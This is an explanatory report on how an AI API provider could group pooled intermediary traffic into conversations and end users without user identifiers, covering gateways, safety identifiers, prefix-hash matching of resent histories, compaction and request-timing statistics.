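# Separating end users in pooled AI API traffic that carries no user identifiers

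## What a provider sees when many people share one API key

Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their language models through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's program sends text to the provider's servers, which send back the model's reply. Every request carries an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account to charge. Often the account holder is not the person who wrote the text. A firm that runs a homework helper or a legal search tool collects what its users type, adds instructions, and sends everything under the firm's single key.

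The provider is the company that runs the model and receives the requests. An intermediary is a firm that sends requests to the provider on behalf of end users, who may be people or customers. Pooled traffic is the stream of many end users' requests that reaches the provider under one key or account. These pools can be very large. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures of 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers' models. A token is a word or a piece of one.

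A provider's rules still apply to the people who share a key. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies equally to the account holder, the end users of products that integrate its model Claude, and customers who come through authorized resellers. To enforce such rules against one person, a provider must first know which of the pooled requests are that person's.

### One request, field by field

Suppose a railway company runs a ticket assistant on Claude. A passenger types "is there a later train?" into her phone. The phone sends that line to the railway's server, which writes a new request and sends it to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Create a Message* reference lists 19 fields for this type of request, including the model, the messages, and a cap on the length of the reply.

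The API key travels in a header, outside these fields. It belongs to the railway and is the same for every passenger. The railway also chooses the model, so the model name helps tell passengers apart only if, say, paying subscribers get a better one. The system prompt, which has its own field in Anthropic's API, holds standing instructions (sell tickets, stay polite, never discuss politics). The railway writes most of it once, though its server may add the passenger's home station or today's date.

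The messages contain what the passenger typed and what the model answered. Anthropic's *Messages examples* explains that the interface is stateless, so the railway has to send the whole history with every request. The request with the tenth question also contains the nine earlier questions and their answers. Anthropic does not require those earlier answers to have come from Claude. The railway can shorten them, rewrite them or insert its own, so the history the provider receives may differ from the actual conversation.

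Tool definitions describe functions that the model can call and the railway's server runs, such as a timetable search. They are usually identical for all passengers. An optional metadata object may contain a pseudonym for the passenger, if the railway supplies one. Another optional field identifies a "container" for reuse across requests. Reusing a container's identifier links those requests, even if the application didn't intend it to.

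Anthropic receives the passenger's words but not most of what her phone revealed, because her connection ends at the railway's server, which opens a separate connection to Anthropic. Her IP address (the network address, which gives a rough location), device type, browser and login cookie all stay with the railway. Anthropic receives the address of the railway's server and the name of the software library the railway uses. Gateways keep such details in their own records. For example, *Module Generation.Stats*, the documentation of a programming library for the gateway OpenRouter, lists fields for the client software, the referring website, a session number and the external user behind each reply.

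In some cases, though, the provider sees the end user's own IP address. For OpenAI's live voice interface, an intermediary's server can obtain a short-lived secret of the kind that appears in OpenAI's *Safety best practices* and pass it to the end user's browser, which then connects directly to OpenAI.

Sun and colleagues describe intermediaries called relays that replace the customer's key with their own, change a model's nickname to the provider's name for it, convert the request to another format, retry after an error, or fall back to a different provider. A provider may therefore receive the same request twice, or receive the third and fifth requests of a conversation while a competitor receives the fourth.

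### Three kinds of intermediary

The ticket assistant is a single-purpose application. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant that runs on several providers' models, is a real and much larger example. All requests from such an application share a subject and fixed instructions. In public versions of Cursor's prompts, these instructions take up more than 1,024 tokens before the user's words begin. Requests from different users are therefore much more alike than letters from two strangers would be.

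A gateway or relay serves many applications at once. OpenRouter is a hosted relay, and LiteLLM is open-source software that a company can use to run its own. Relay traffic is more varied because each application has its own system prompt. It also has more layers, since a relay's customer may be one programmer, an application with thousands of users, or another relay. Even if a provider could tell the relay's customers apart, it would still need to separate the end users.

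Some services pool their users' traffic to hide individual users. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai, for instance, forwards chats to model companies from DuckDuckGo's own servers and presents this as a privacy protection. Such a service has good reason not to send a stable pseudonym for each user, since the provider could use it to link many of that user's chats.

An operator may also have commercial reasons not to help the provider tell end users apart. Sub2API, another open-source gateway, shares the quota of consumer subscriptions among many customers, and its documentation includes a warning that this may break the providers' terms. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI's services agreement forbids the resale of accounts and seats. The agreement does allow a customer to build a product on the API and offer it to end users.

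### Many customers, few credentials

An intermediary could hold a separate provider key for each of its customers, so that the provider would not have to separate their traffic itself. Common gateway software does this only if the operator sets it up. Sun and colleagues read the source code of five open-source gateways (NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API) and found that, by default, none of them uses the customer's identity to pick a provider key. NewAPI picks a key at random for each request, and uni-api rotates through the available keys by default. Sub2API bases its choice on markers such as the session, which may keep a conversation on one account.

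Three of the five choose a key separately for each request, so an operator who buys more keys spreads each customer's requests across all of them. This is worse for the provider than many people sharing one key, because each person's requests also appear under many keys.

All five gateways do let an operator reserve a key for a single customer. Sun and colleagues did not estimate how many operators do this, so their finding is about the software as shipped. The evidence about running services comes from the prompt cache. Providers store the processed form of a long opening passage, charge less when a later request begins with the same passage, and report in the reply how many tokens came from the cache. If one customer's request uses a cache entry that another customer created, the provider has evidently treated them as the same customer.

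The test takes four requests. Customer A sends a long random text, and customer B sends the same text. Then A repeats it, to confirm that the cache is working, and B sends an unrelated text, to confirm that the cache doesn't report a match for every text. When two customers of a gateway shared one OpenAI key, the cached token counts for the four requests were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0, in that order, in all five gateways. On OpenRouter, B's request matched A's cache entry in all five trials when OpenRouter supplied the provider key, and in none of five when each customer used their own key. Five trials are few, and switching between those arrangements changes the routing and capacity as well as the key, but the difference is what one would expect if OpenRouter's ordinary customers reach the provider under a shared credential.

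A relay that wanted to isolate all its customers would soon run out of cache domains, the units whose caches the provider keeps apart. Sun and colleagues counted how many cache domains each type of credential offers, using the vendors' documentation as of 8 August 2026.

| Credential the relay holds | Smallest unit with its own cache | How many the relay can get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API key | Organization | Further organizations only on request to OpenAI |
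| Anthropic API key, direct or on two partner platforms | Workspace | 100 per organization |
| Anthropic through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Organization | One per organization |
| Consumer subscription login | None on offer | One per account |

If there are more customers (*N*) than domains (*D*), some customers must share a domain. A relay with 10,000 customers and one Anthropic organization would have 100 customers in each workspace even if it spread them evenly.

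These limits concern caches, though, and a provider needs only a label to sort requests. Separate keys inside one workspace would supply that label, even if the keys shared a cache. So the shortage of domains explains why a large relay cannot fully isolate its customers from one another, but the missing labels result from the defaults and from what operators choose to send.

### Labels the intermediary may supply

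A simpler label is the end-user identifier, an optional request field in which the intermediary gives a stable pseudonym for the end user. OpenAI's version is `safety_identifier`, which replaces the older `user` field, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. OpenAI advises intermediaries to hash the username or email address, which turns the same input into the same unreadable string each time. Intermediaries can use a session ID for visitors who have not logged in, but a visitor who returns in a new session then looks like a new user. OpenAI recommends the field for products with individual users but does not require it, and the intermediary has to supply it again for each interface and session.

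Anthropic's equivalent is `metadata.user_id`. It should be a random or hashed value that contains no name, email address or phone number, and Anthropic may use it to help detect abuse. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* lets customers decide whether to send the ID, and says that doing so can help the company pinpoint violations more precisely.

Gateways translate between these fields. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, a page last updated on 8 September 2026, says that an application sets one value of up to 64 characters, which the gateway forwards as `safety_identifier` to OpenAI and Meta and as `metadata.user_id` to Anthropic. The value stays the same when a request falls back from one provider to another.

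An application can send OpenRouter a `user` value, which OpenRouter never forwards in raw form. When a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter uses the value to compute a hashed identity and sends that instead, as OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains. If the application sends no value, all its requests reach the provider under a single identity for the application's account. A provider that receives this identity can still tell one OpenRouter account from another, so it has to separate only the users of one application, rather than everyone on OpenRouter.

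An intermediary that leaves the field empty risks losing access for all its users. OpenAI monitors traffic to models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if suspicious activity passes a threshold and the organization has not implemented a per-user identifier, OpenAI may temporarily revoke the entire organization's access. If the organization sends a unique identifier for each end user, OpenAI may instead revoke only the affected user's access, after human review and warnings. OpenAI has discretion in both cases, so sending identifiers makes an organization-wide cutoff less likely but doesn't rule it out.

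OpenAI can block a single identifier from its models for suspicious biological or chemical activity, and currently has no way to unblock it. After repeated violations, OpenAI can still cut off the whole organization. OpenRouter similarly warns that if an application sends no identifiers, a block triggered by one end user can affect all of its users.

*LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) searched 692 open-source projects for "anonymous inference calls", in which code that clearly handles several users sends the model a request without identifying the user. The study's tool flagged only 5 projects, but it examines one file at a time and flags a call only if that file shows signs of multiple users, such as a session number. Many projects send requests through a shared wrapper in another file, where the tool would miss the omission. The researchers urge caution about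 the figure, and it cannot be used to estimate how much traffic arrives without user identifiers.

Some intermediaries unintentionally give the provider a label for each customer. In Sub2API, the component that connects to xAI's Grok models derives a cache setting from each customer's key so that customers do not read one another's cache entries. Sun and colleagues propose a similar scheme for relays in general, which puts a secret-keyed hash of the customer's identity in the request. Both values also depend on the model, so a customer who uses two models appears under two different values. The proposed hash also depends on the provider or deployment. For requests to one model on one deployment, a customer's value stays the same until the relay changes its scheme, so a provider could use it to group those requests by customer.

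### Separation and naming

When requests arrive without user labels, the provider has only the requests themselves to work from, and separating users takes three steps, each harder than the last. Suppose the railway sends 1,000 requests in an afternoon. The provider would first group them into conversations, in which each request continues the one before. The history repeated from one request to the next makes this much easier. It would then have to decide which conversations come from the same passenger, which is harder because a conversation about Tuesday's refund need not repeat any of Monday's about a lost umbrella. Finally, it might try to identify a passenger, which requires a fact that links the passenger to something outside the pool, such as a booking name or an account elsewhere.

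Separation means grouping requests into conversations, and conversations by end user, without identifying anyone. Naming means linking a group to a known account or a real person. Either can happen without the other. When OpenAI blocks a hashed identifier, it acts against one user without knowing their name. A passenger who pastes in an email with her signature at the bottom has named herself in that request, but her other requests are still not linked to her.

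A provider seldom needs a user's name to enforce its rules, because the intermediary usually has the name or something close to it. Cloudflare's *User Insights*, for example, lets a gateway operator look up each user's requests, sessions and spending. A provider that had separated the traffic could report one group of requests to the intermediary and let it find the account.

Anthropic is testing a way for intermediaries to supply more than a pseudonym. In the beta feature described in Anthropic's *Create User Profile*, a platform registers a customer once and then sends the profile's ID in a header with each of that customer's requests. The profile can include a real name, a country and a hash of the email address, all optional. Anthropic notes in *User Profiles* that it does not verify these details. The platform can also generate a link that sends the customer to Anthropic's Verification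 Portal. An "application" profile represents an individual end user, so it can both separate that user's traffic and identify the user. A "passthrough" profile represents a company to which the platform resells access, and it does not separate that company's end users from one another.

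## Joining requests into conversations

The easiest requests to group by end user are those that continue the same conversation. Anthropic makes its customers resend the conversation history with each request, and DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation* and OpenAI's *Conversation state* give developers the same instruction. The provider has therefore already seen most of an end user's second request, and its own model wrote part of it.

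Agents, programs that call a model repeatedly and run tools between calls, often build each request by extending the previous one. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, adds each tool result to the end of the history and sends everything again. The new prompt therefore begins with the old one, word for word, as its prefix.

### The matching rule

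*The Storage View of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) uses this overlap to sort a research agent's calls into conversations. Under its rule, a request continues an earlier one if it begins with the earlier request's messages and the model's reply, all unchanged. If several earlier requests fit, it continues the one with the longest match. A request that matches nothing starts a new conversation.

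Comparing every new request with every stored one would take far too long on a busy API, but a provider can get the same result with hashes. Write the messages of a request as *m*₁, *m*₂, ..., *m*ₙ and the hash function as *H*. The provider computes a running hash:

*h*₁ = *H*(*m*₁), then *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *m*ᵢ) for each later message.

Each hash takes the previous one as input, so changing any of the first five messages changes *h*₅. After the model replies with *r*, the provider computes *H*(*h*ₙ, *r*) and stores the result with a conversation number. When another request comes in, the provider computes its running hashes and looks them up in the store, starting with the one that covers the most messages. The first match identifies the conversation. A request with 40 messages needs at most 40 lookups, however many conversations are in the store. Serving software such as vLLM already chains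 hashes this way, over blocks of 16 tokens, to find prompt text it has processed before.

Suppose two passengers open the ticket assistant within a minute of each other and both type "is there a later train?" In the table, S is the railway's system prompt, Q is their question, and Q3, Q4 and Q5 are the new questions in requests 3, 4 and 5. Rn is the model's reply to request n.

| Request | What the provider receives | Longest stored match | Result |
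|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, Q | None | Starts conversation A |
| 2 | S, Q | None | Starts conversation B |
| 3 | S, Q, R1, Q3 | S, Q, R1 | Joins A |
| 4 | S, Q, R2, Q4 | S, Q, R2 | Joins B |
| 5 | S, Q, R1, Q3, R3, Q5 | S, Q, R1, Q3, R3 | Joins A |

Requests 1 and 2 are identical, but the provider does not join them, because it stores only sequences that end in a reply. It can tell the two conversations apart once requests 3 and 4 include the replies R1 and R2.

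The rule also works when a turn is missing. If the railway used a relay that sent request 3 to a competitor, request 5 would still begin with S, Q, R1, and the provider would still place it in conversation A.

### Why the model's reply is good evidence

A model usually picks each token at random from several plausible ones, so it rarely writes the same long answer twice. Suppose, for illustration, that a second attempt has an 80% chance of matching the first at each token. Two replies of three tokens would then be identical about half the time, two of ten tokens about one time in nine, and two of 100 tokens about one time in five billion.

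A shared system prompt, by contrast, is no evidence, since the railway sends it for every passenger. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Worth Caching*, measured how often different kinds of text could be reused from another conversation's cache. The rate was 85.7% for system prompts, 13.6% for users' prompts, 1.5% for the model's responses and 0.0% for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

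Part of that difference arises because a cached reply can be reused only if all the text before it also matches, which rules out replies to unusual questions. But the running hash imposes the same condition, so 1.5% is a fair guide to how often a reply would mislead the provider in traffic like theirs.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings of coding agents working on independent problems. An average session had 233 matches with text from other sessions, each a 16-token block, and 99% of these matches were in the system prompt and tool definitions.

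This method is weakest when replies are short, because different users can receive the same one. If the model answered both passengers with "Yes, at 18:42", the provider would store the same value for requests 1 and 2 and could not tell which of them request 3 continues. Treating them as one conversation would put two end users in one group, which is a false merge. A more careful provider would mark the value as ambiguous and start a new group at request 3. Request 5 would still join request 3 through the longer reply R3, so the two requests would lose only their link to the opening question.

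Long replies can repeat too. If an application sets the model to choose the likeliest token every time, identical questions tend to get identical answers. An intermediary may also save an answer and give it to everyone who asks the same thing. The second passenger's follow-up would then contain a reply that the provider generated for the first passenger, and the provider would wrongly join their requests because a long matching reply looks like strong evidence.

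The benchmark τ²-bench is an extreme case. Chen and colleagues found that an average session in its telecom tasks had 611 block matches with other sessions. About two-fifths were in the user's messages, and a substantial part of the rest were in the model's replies and the tool results. The recordings combine runs by four or five models, so the same scripted tasks probably came up repeatedly. Few real users follow a script so closely, but an application that fills in the same form all day might come close.

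### Explicit links and cheaper rules

The provider doesn't need to match requests when a request identifies the earlier one it follows. OpenAI's Responses API accepts an optional `previous_response_id`, which links a request exactly to an earlier one by referring to the reply stored on OpenAI's servers. According to Bolin, Codex omits this field mainly to keep each request self-contained and to support customers under Zero Data Retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI does not store their data.

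Even without that field, a resent history may contain strings that the provider issued. Each tool call from Codex's model has its own ID, which Codex sends back with the tool's result. Codex also returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form. These strings identify an earlier reply even if its visible text was only "Done". OpenAI advises developers who manage their own history with its reasoning models to keep every item of the earlier output, so the strings should be common in traffic from well-built applications. A relay that converts requests between formats could remove them.

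Some intermediaries supply a conversation label. LLM Gateway, a service that forwards requests to several providers, turns the customer's session ID into a keyed hash and sends it to OpenAI and some others as `prompt_cache_key` to get more cache hits. The hash stays the same throughout a session, so the provider can also use it to group requests that belong together.

Routing software often uses a simpler rule, because it only needs to send a conversation's turns to the same place. NVIDIA's *Sticky Routing* hashes the system prompt together with the first user message and uses the result as the conversation's key. By default, OpenRouter's *Prompt caching* hashes the first system message and the first message after it. In the example with two passengers, either method would put all five requests in one conversation. This hardly matters for routing, since the two strangers' requests would just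 go to the same model or provider, but it would be a false merge for a provider trying to separate users.

One advantage of an opening hash is that later changes to the history don't affect it. The code change *feat(gateway): replace content markers with fingerprint-based session tracking* describes a gateway that combines this hash with a message count. The gateway hashes the first user message, then checks whether the number of messages is within 20 of the session's last count. An ordinary turn adds two to six messages, while branching off from an earlier point may reduce the count from 600 to 300. The gateway previously put a session marker in the model's first reply, where it was visible in the chat window.

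A provider that kept no text could match requests by length. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) used this method because its year of records contained no prompts. For each request, it searched the same user's ten previous requests for one to the same model and endpoint whose input and output together were shorter than the new input. If several qualified, it chose the one closest in length to the new input. The search relied on user IDs, which pooled traffic lacks. Without them, many unrelated requests from thousands of users would have suitable lengths by chance, so the method would work far less well.

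### Edited, trimmed and branching histories

The matching rule depends on the history coming back intact, and users and applications change histories in several ways.

If a passenger rewrites her third question, the new request still contains her first two questions and their replies. The provider matches these to the original conversation and records the new request as a branch of it. If she rewrites her first question, the text before the change contains no reply to match, so the provider starts a new conversation. This error, called a false split, spreads one end user over several groups.

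Regenerated answers cause less trouble. The application sends the same request again, the model writes a second reply, and the provider stores both. Whichever reply the passenger continues from will appear in the next request and match a stored copy. The two identical requests are also easy to join if they contain an earlier reply. But when a conversation's first question arrives twice, the provider cannot tell whether one passenger wanted a better answer, two passengers asked the same question, or a relay retried after an error.

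Trimming the history does more damage. Alibaba Cloud's *Multi-turn conversations* recommends shortening histories through truncation, summarization or retrieval to save tokens. Truncation usually drops the oldest messages, so the request begins partway through the conversation and every running hash changes.

A provider can repair some of these breaks with a second store that contains a hash of each reply on its own. If a later request contains that reply anywhere, even after the opening messages have gone, the provider can join it to the request that produced the reply. This causes more collisions, because a short reply such as "Yes, at 18:42" now matches regardless of the question before it. Storing only replies above a minimum length would avoid most of these collisions.

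A small change near the top of the prompt can have the same effect as trimming. If the railway's server puts the current time in the system prompt, each request differs from the last before the conversation begins. The provider can start its running hash after the system prompt, which loses little because the system prompt isn't the part that helps join requests. NVIDIA warns that its own key changes every turn when an application alters the opening this way.

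However, intermediaries have a financial reason to leave histories unchanged. OpenAI reuses cached work only if the entire prefix matches, and cached tokens cost about a tenth as much as fresh ones. Bolin reports that when a Codex user changes the working directory mid-conversation, Codex records the change in a new message instead of editing the earlier one. The Codex team also had to fix a bug that listed tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. Keeping earlier content unchanged also makes Codex's requests easy to join into conversations.

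Parallel sub-agents are harder to handle because their requests never shared a history. Chen and colleagues ran Open Deep Research, a program in which a supervising agent writes a research brief and assigns subtopics to several researcher agents that work at the same time. Each agent keeps its own history. Over 50 tasks, the program made 1,973 calls to the model, about 40 per task. The matching rule split each task's calls into about 33 separate chains, averaging 1.2 calls each.

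In pooled traffic, a single person's question to such a program would look like 33 conversations. The researchers had reduced the number of agents and rounds to fit a small model, so the exact count is a poor guide to other systems. They also ran the tasks one at a time, so they never tested whether the rule confuses one user with another.

Several chains contain the same research brief, after different openings, and the final report draws on findings that the researcher agents wrote. A provider could therefore connect many of the chains by searching for its model's own sentences anywhere in later requests. It would have to search for passages, because a hash of the whole message no longer matches once an agent wraps the brief in other instructions.

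### When a summary replaces the history

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, many agents compact it by replacing the history with a short summary. The next request no longer begins with anything the provider has stored.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in everyday programming, using the logs that Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keep on the user's computer. The logs came from 43 developers, including members of the research team, and ran from September 2025 to June 2026. They contained 4,265 sessions, 357,161 model calls and 432,510 tool calls.

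A session in this dataset corresponds roughly to a conversation. In each session, the developer sets one or more tasks, such as repairing a failing test, and the agent makes a series of model calls to complete each task, running tools as it goes. The average session had 9.2 tasks, though at least half of sessions had only one, and the average task took 8.8 calls. Most calls follow a tool result rather than a new message from the developer.

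Between compactions, the histories were very stable. The input grew from one call to the next in 99.6% of cases for Claude Code and 96.6% for Codex. Growth alone does not prove that the earlier text was unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues removed the text from the data they released. But the providers' prompt caches, which reuse only exact matches, supplied 95.7% of all input tokens, so most of each history must have been resent word for word.

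Codex was less regular when the developer sent a new instruction. In 31% of those calls the input was shorter than in the call before, usually by less than 64,000 tokens and often by less than 1,024. The cache still supplied 78.2% of Codex's input tokens at such points, even though some entries had expired while the developer was thinking. So the beginnings of the histories were mostly intact, and a provider looking for the longest match would usually still have found one.

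Zhu and colleagues counted a compaction when the token count dropped by at least 64,000 from a level near the session's peak and did not recover quickly over the next three calls. They found 1,519 compactions. At least one occurred in 9.7% of sessions, with rates of 18.4% for Codex and 4.5% for Claude Code. They attribute the difference to Codex's smaller limit.

Fewer than one call in 200 was a compaction, but sessions with any compactions averaged 3.7. A provider using only the matching rule would split these sessions into almost five pieces on average. The true number of breaks may be higher, since an agent with a smaller limit could compact its history without dropping 64,000 tokens. The figures also come from one group of developers, many of them computer systems researchers, whose sessions may be longer or shorter than other people's.

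Whether the provider can reconnect the chain depends on who wrote the summary. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command, and Codex sent the full conversation to the model with instructions to summarize it. That request still continued the old chain. Codex then used the model's reply, the summary, as the new input for later turns, so the provider had generated the text that opened the next part of the conversation. The provider could find that text by its hash if it stored a hash of each reply and the program did not alter the summary or put other text around it in the same message. Otherwise, the provider would have to search for the passage.

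Codex now compacts conversations through a special OpenAI endpoint, which returns a shorter list of items to replace the history. The list includes an encrypted item that only OpenAI can read. Codex sends the list in its next request, and the provider can match the encrypted string exactly. This match is better evidence than a match on an ordinary reply, because a long encrypted string is very unlikely to occur twice by chance.

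Neither Bolin nor Zhu and colleagues tried to reconnect compacted conversations in pooled traffic, so this is an inference from how the programs work. It also fails when an intermediary summarizes with another company's model or with a small one on its own servers, because the provider has never seen the summary. In those cases, the best remaining evidence is any recent message that the intermediary left in place after the summary.

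### From single calls to long agent sessions

Prefix matching is useful only if requests continue one another, and most API requests to Alibaba's cloud service apparently did not. In *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) studied two sets of records from the service, from December 2024 and February 2025. One covered people using Alibaba's own chatbot and related tools, and the other covered businesses calling a model through the API. For each follow-up request, the system had recorded the ID of the request before it.

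In the chatbot records, 47% of plain text requests continued an earlier one, and the shares for file analysis and web search were similar. In the API records, the share was 0.08%. Many API customers ran programs that completed each task, such as translating a document or classifying a message, in a single request. Single-turn requests produced 97% of the cache hits in the API records, mainly because each program sent the same system prompt every time. Nearly all of those hits would have been useless to a provider trying to separate users.

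The 0.08% figure may be too low. API customers assemble the conversation history themselves, so Alibaba's system would have missed their conversations if it recorded links only for those it managed. In a two-hour sample of Alibaba's API traffic, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2% of the distinct text blocks accounted for 80% of the cache hits. This suggests that the system did not miss many conversations, because a few system prompts repeated thousands of times would produce that pattern, whereas thousands of growing conversations would spread the hits over far more text.

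Agents have since changed what API traffic can look like. Chen and colleagues put datasets from several sources into a common form, which allows a rough comparison.

| Dataset | Type of use | Average model calls per session |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, API | Business programs | 1.0 |
| Alibaba, chat | Chatbot | 1.9 |
| WildChat | Chatbot | 2.3 |
| SWE-bench recordings | Coding agents on test problems | 46.8 |
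| TraceLab | Coding agents in daily use | 83.4 |

The Alibaba samples cover only two hours, which cuts off longer conversations, but that cannot explain a gap this wide. The provider can join more than 80 requests with high confidence in an average TraceLab session.

TraceLab covers only coding agents, so it cannot provide a new figure to replace Alibaba's 0.08% for API traffic as a whole. Nixon and colleagues analysed a broader set of records, covering 6.12 billion requests made over the year to April 2026 to a company that hosts thousands of models. In the last two months, most requests took either almost none or almost all of their input from the cache. The researchers interpret this as a mixture of new and continued conversations. However, single requests with a long fixed template and a short question would also take almost all of their input from the cache, so the pattern cannot be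 used to count conversations reliably. Users' requests also came closer together towards the end of the period, which Nixon and colleagues think may reflect the spread of agents.

Longer sessions mean more requests per conversation, but they do not help the provider link one conversation to another, because each new conversation starts with an empty history. A provider that correctly joined every call in TraceLab would have 4,265 conversations from 43 developers, an average of about 99 each, but could not use prefix matching to tell which conversations came from the same developer.

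## What request timing reveals

Prefix matching cannot link a user's separate conversations, but the provider also records when each request arrives, without needing the intermediary's help. Over seconds, arrival times help distinguish automated requests from those of a person who pauses to read and type. Over hours, they reflect a user's working day, time zone and sleep. Over weeks, they show recurring jobs and when users join or leave.

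### Seconds: programs and people

A coding agent sends its next request as soon as a tool finishes running, but after it completes a task, the next request comes only once the developer has read the result and typed something new. Zhu and colleagues measured both delays in the logs of their 43 developers, along with the time the model took to write its responses.

| What the session is waiting for | Half end within | 90% end within | 99% end within |
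|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | 0.3 seconds | 13.6 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| The model | 5.7 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| The developer | 1.4 minutes | 20.6 minutes | 13.9 hours |

The provider knows when its reply ended, so it can subtract the time the model took from the gap between two requests. Most of the remaining time is taken by the tool or the developer.

The median wait for a developer is about 280 times the median wait for a tool, but the two distributions overlap. About 4% of tool calls last more than a minute, and requests that follow a tool result outnumber those that follow a developer's message by nine to one, so a two-minute gap could easily be either. Some tool waits are also waits for a person, because one of Claude Code's tools is for asking the developer questions. If the developer types a message while the agent is working, it is sent with the next tool result,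 so its timing is that of a tool result.

A provider that reads the requests can see whether the latest message is a tool result or typed text, so it needs timing to tell them apart only if it keeps no text. But where the history is broken, the time between requests can help the provider decide which earlier request a new one follows.

Fang and colleagues measured the time from one request to the next within a conversation, including the time the model took to reply. In a two-hour sample from Alibaba's chat service, the median gap was 110.6 seconds, and 95% of gaps were under 20 minutes. In 370 recorded runs of Claude Code, the median was 8.5 seconds, and 95% of gaps were under 126 seconds. The chat sample cannot contain a gap longer than two hours, so it misses people who come back after lunch or the next morning.

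Both sets of gaps roughly follow a log-normal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. Fang and colleagues write that each session has its own log-normal distribution, which might let a provider recognise a person's pace from one conversation to the next. However, the fits they report use one curve for all chat sessions and one for all agent sessions. The chat sample has only about two gaps per session, far too few to estimate a separate curve for each. These fits therefore describe how people and agents behave in general, and a provider cannot use them to determine whether one user is reliably faster than another.

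### How a gap changes the odds

Statisticians express this kind of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the gap if the two requests belong together divided by its probability if they do not. Multiplying the earlier odds that they belong together by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose the railway trims its histories, and a request arrives that continues nothing in the provider's store. The provider wants to know whether it came from a passenger whose last request arrived *t* seconds earlier. To keep the example simple, assume that she sends exactly one more request, and that every other passenger sends one at a random moment in the same two hours, or 7,200 seconds. The likelihood ratio is then:

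LR(*t*) = *f*(*t*) ÷ (1/7,200) = 7,200 × *f*(*t*)

Here *f* is the log-normal density:

*f*(*t*) = exp(−(ln *t* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²) / (*t* *σ* √(2π))

Fang and colleagues estimated *μ* = 4.82 and *σ* = 1.25 for chat, and *μ* = 2.28 and *σ* = 1.34 for agents. These values give the following ratios.

| Gap | Likelihood ratio, chat | Likelihood ratio, agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 30 | 214 |
| 1 minute | 32 | 14 |
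| 10 minutes | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| 30 minutes | 0.13 | 0.0006 |

A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the requests belong together, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If the pool has only one other passenger, the odds that the request is hers start even, and a one-minute gap in a chat raises them to 32 to 1. With 499 other passengers, the odds start at 1 to 499, and the same gap raises them only to about 1 to 15, a 6% chance. She is still more likely to have sent the request than any other single passenger, but one of the other 499 probably sent it.

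The smallest ratios in the table exaggerate the evidence against a link, because long gaps are more common than the fitted curves predict. The curve for agents predicts that 1% of gaps will exceed 221 seconds, but in the data 1% exceeded 454 seconds. A provider that relied on the curve would too readily split an agent's work after a slow tool call.

### Conversations that overlap

One person can't type two questions at once, so if two conversations alternate every few seconds for ten minutes, each with newly typed text, they probably come from two people. In a large pool, hundreds of conversations may overlap at any moment. This overlap gives the provider a reason to attribute many pairs of conversations to different users, but it doesn't show which of the remaining conversations come from the same user.

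Even this inference fails when one person runs several agents. A developer may set one agent to fix a bug and another to update the documentation, and both will send requests every few seconds. A single question to Open Deep Research has the same effect.

Simultaneous requests under one user label are common in the year of records that Nixon and colleagues studied. About half of repeat requests from the same user to the same model arrived within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, and about 80% within 10 seconds. Few replies finish in 0.1 seconds, so many of those requests must have overlapped. Some of this traffic probably came from applications that each served many users, so the figures don't measure how often individual people work in parallel.

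The timing of parallel agents can also help the provider link conversations from the same user. When a supervising agent delegates work, its own conversation may pause while new ones begin. Zhu and colleagues found that calls to Claude Code's tool for launching another agent can take minutes. Suppose one conversation pauses, three others start within a second, and the first resumes when the last of the three finishes. In a small pool, that would be fair evidence that all four came from one user. In a pool where new conversations start every second, the pattern would have to recur several times to be fair evidence.

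### Hours: working days and return visits

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that traffic to Alibaba's models peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning. Nixon and colleagues found the heaviest traffic on weekdays, in the afternoon and evening Greenwich time. These patterns come from many users combined, so to learn when one person is active, a provider must already have linked a set of that person's requests.

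Long conversations can supply such a set. In the logs Zhu and colleagues collected, 1% of sessions lasted more than 206 hours, or over eight days. A session like that could show when a developer usually works and sleeps, and the provider could then look for other conversations that are active at the same hours.

Knowing what hours a user is active narrows the search only a little. If 500 users were spread evenly over 24 time zones, each zone would have about 21. Real users are less evenly spread, and nearly all the railway's passengers probably live in the same zone. A provider could make better use of daily rhythms by checking whether each group of requests comes from one person. A group that contains newly typed questions at every hour of the day for a week probably includes more than one.

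The time between visits may be less personal than it seems. In *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (2014), Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues examined gaps between the same user's actions on seven systems, including Wikipedia and AOL's search engine. Most of the data had two peaks, at around a minute and around a day, with a valley near one hour. The researchers fitted a log-normal curve to each peak and set the cut-off between sessions at the gap length equally likely to belong to either. The cut-off was 46 minutes for Wikipedia's desktop readers and 115 minutes for AOL searches, and they recommend about an hour as a general rule.

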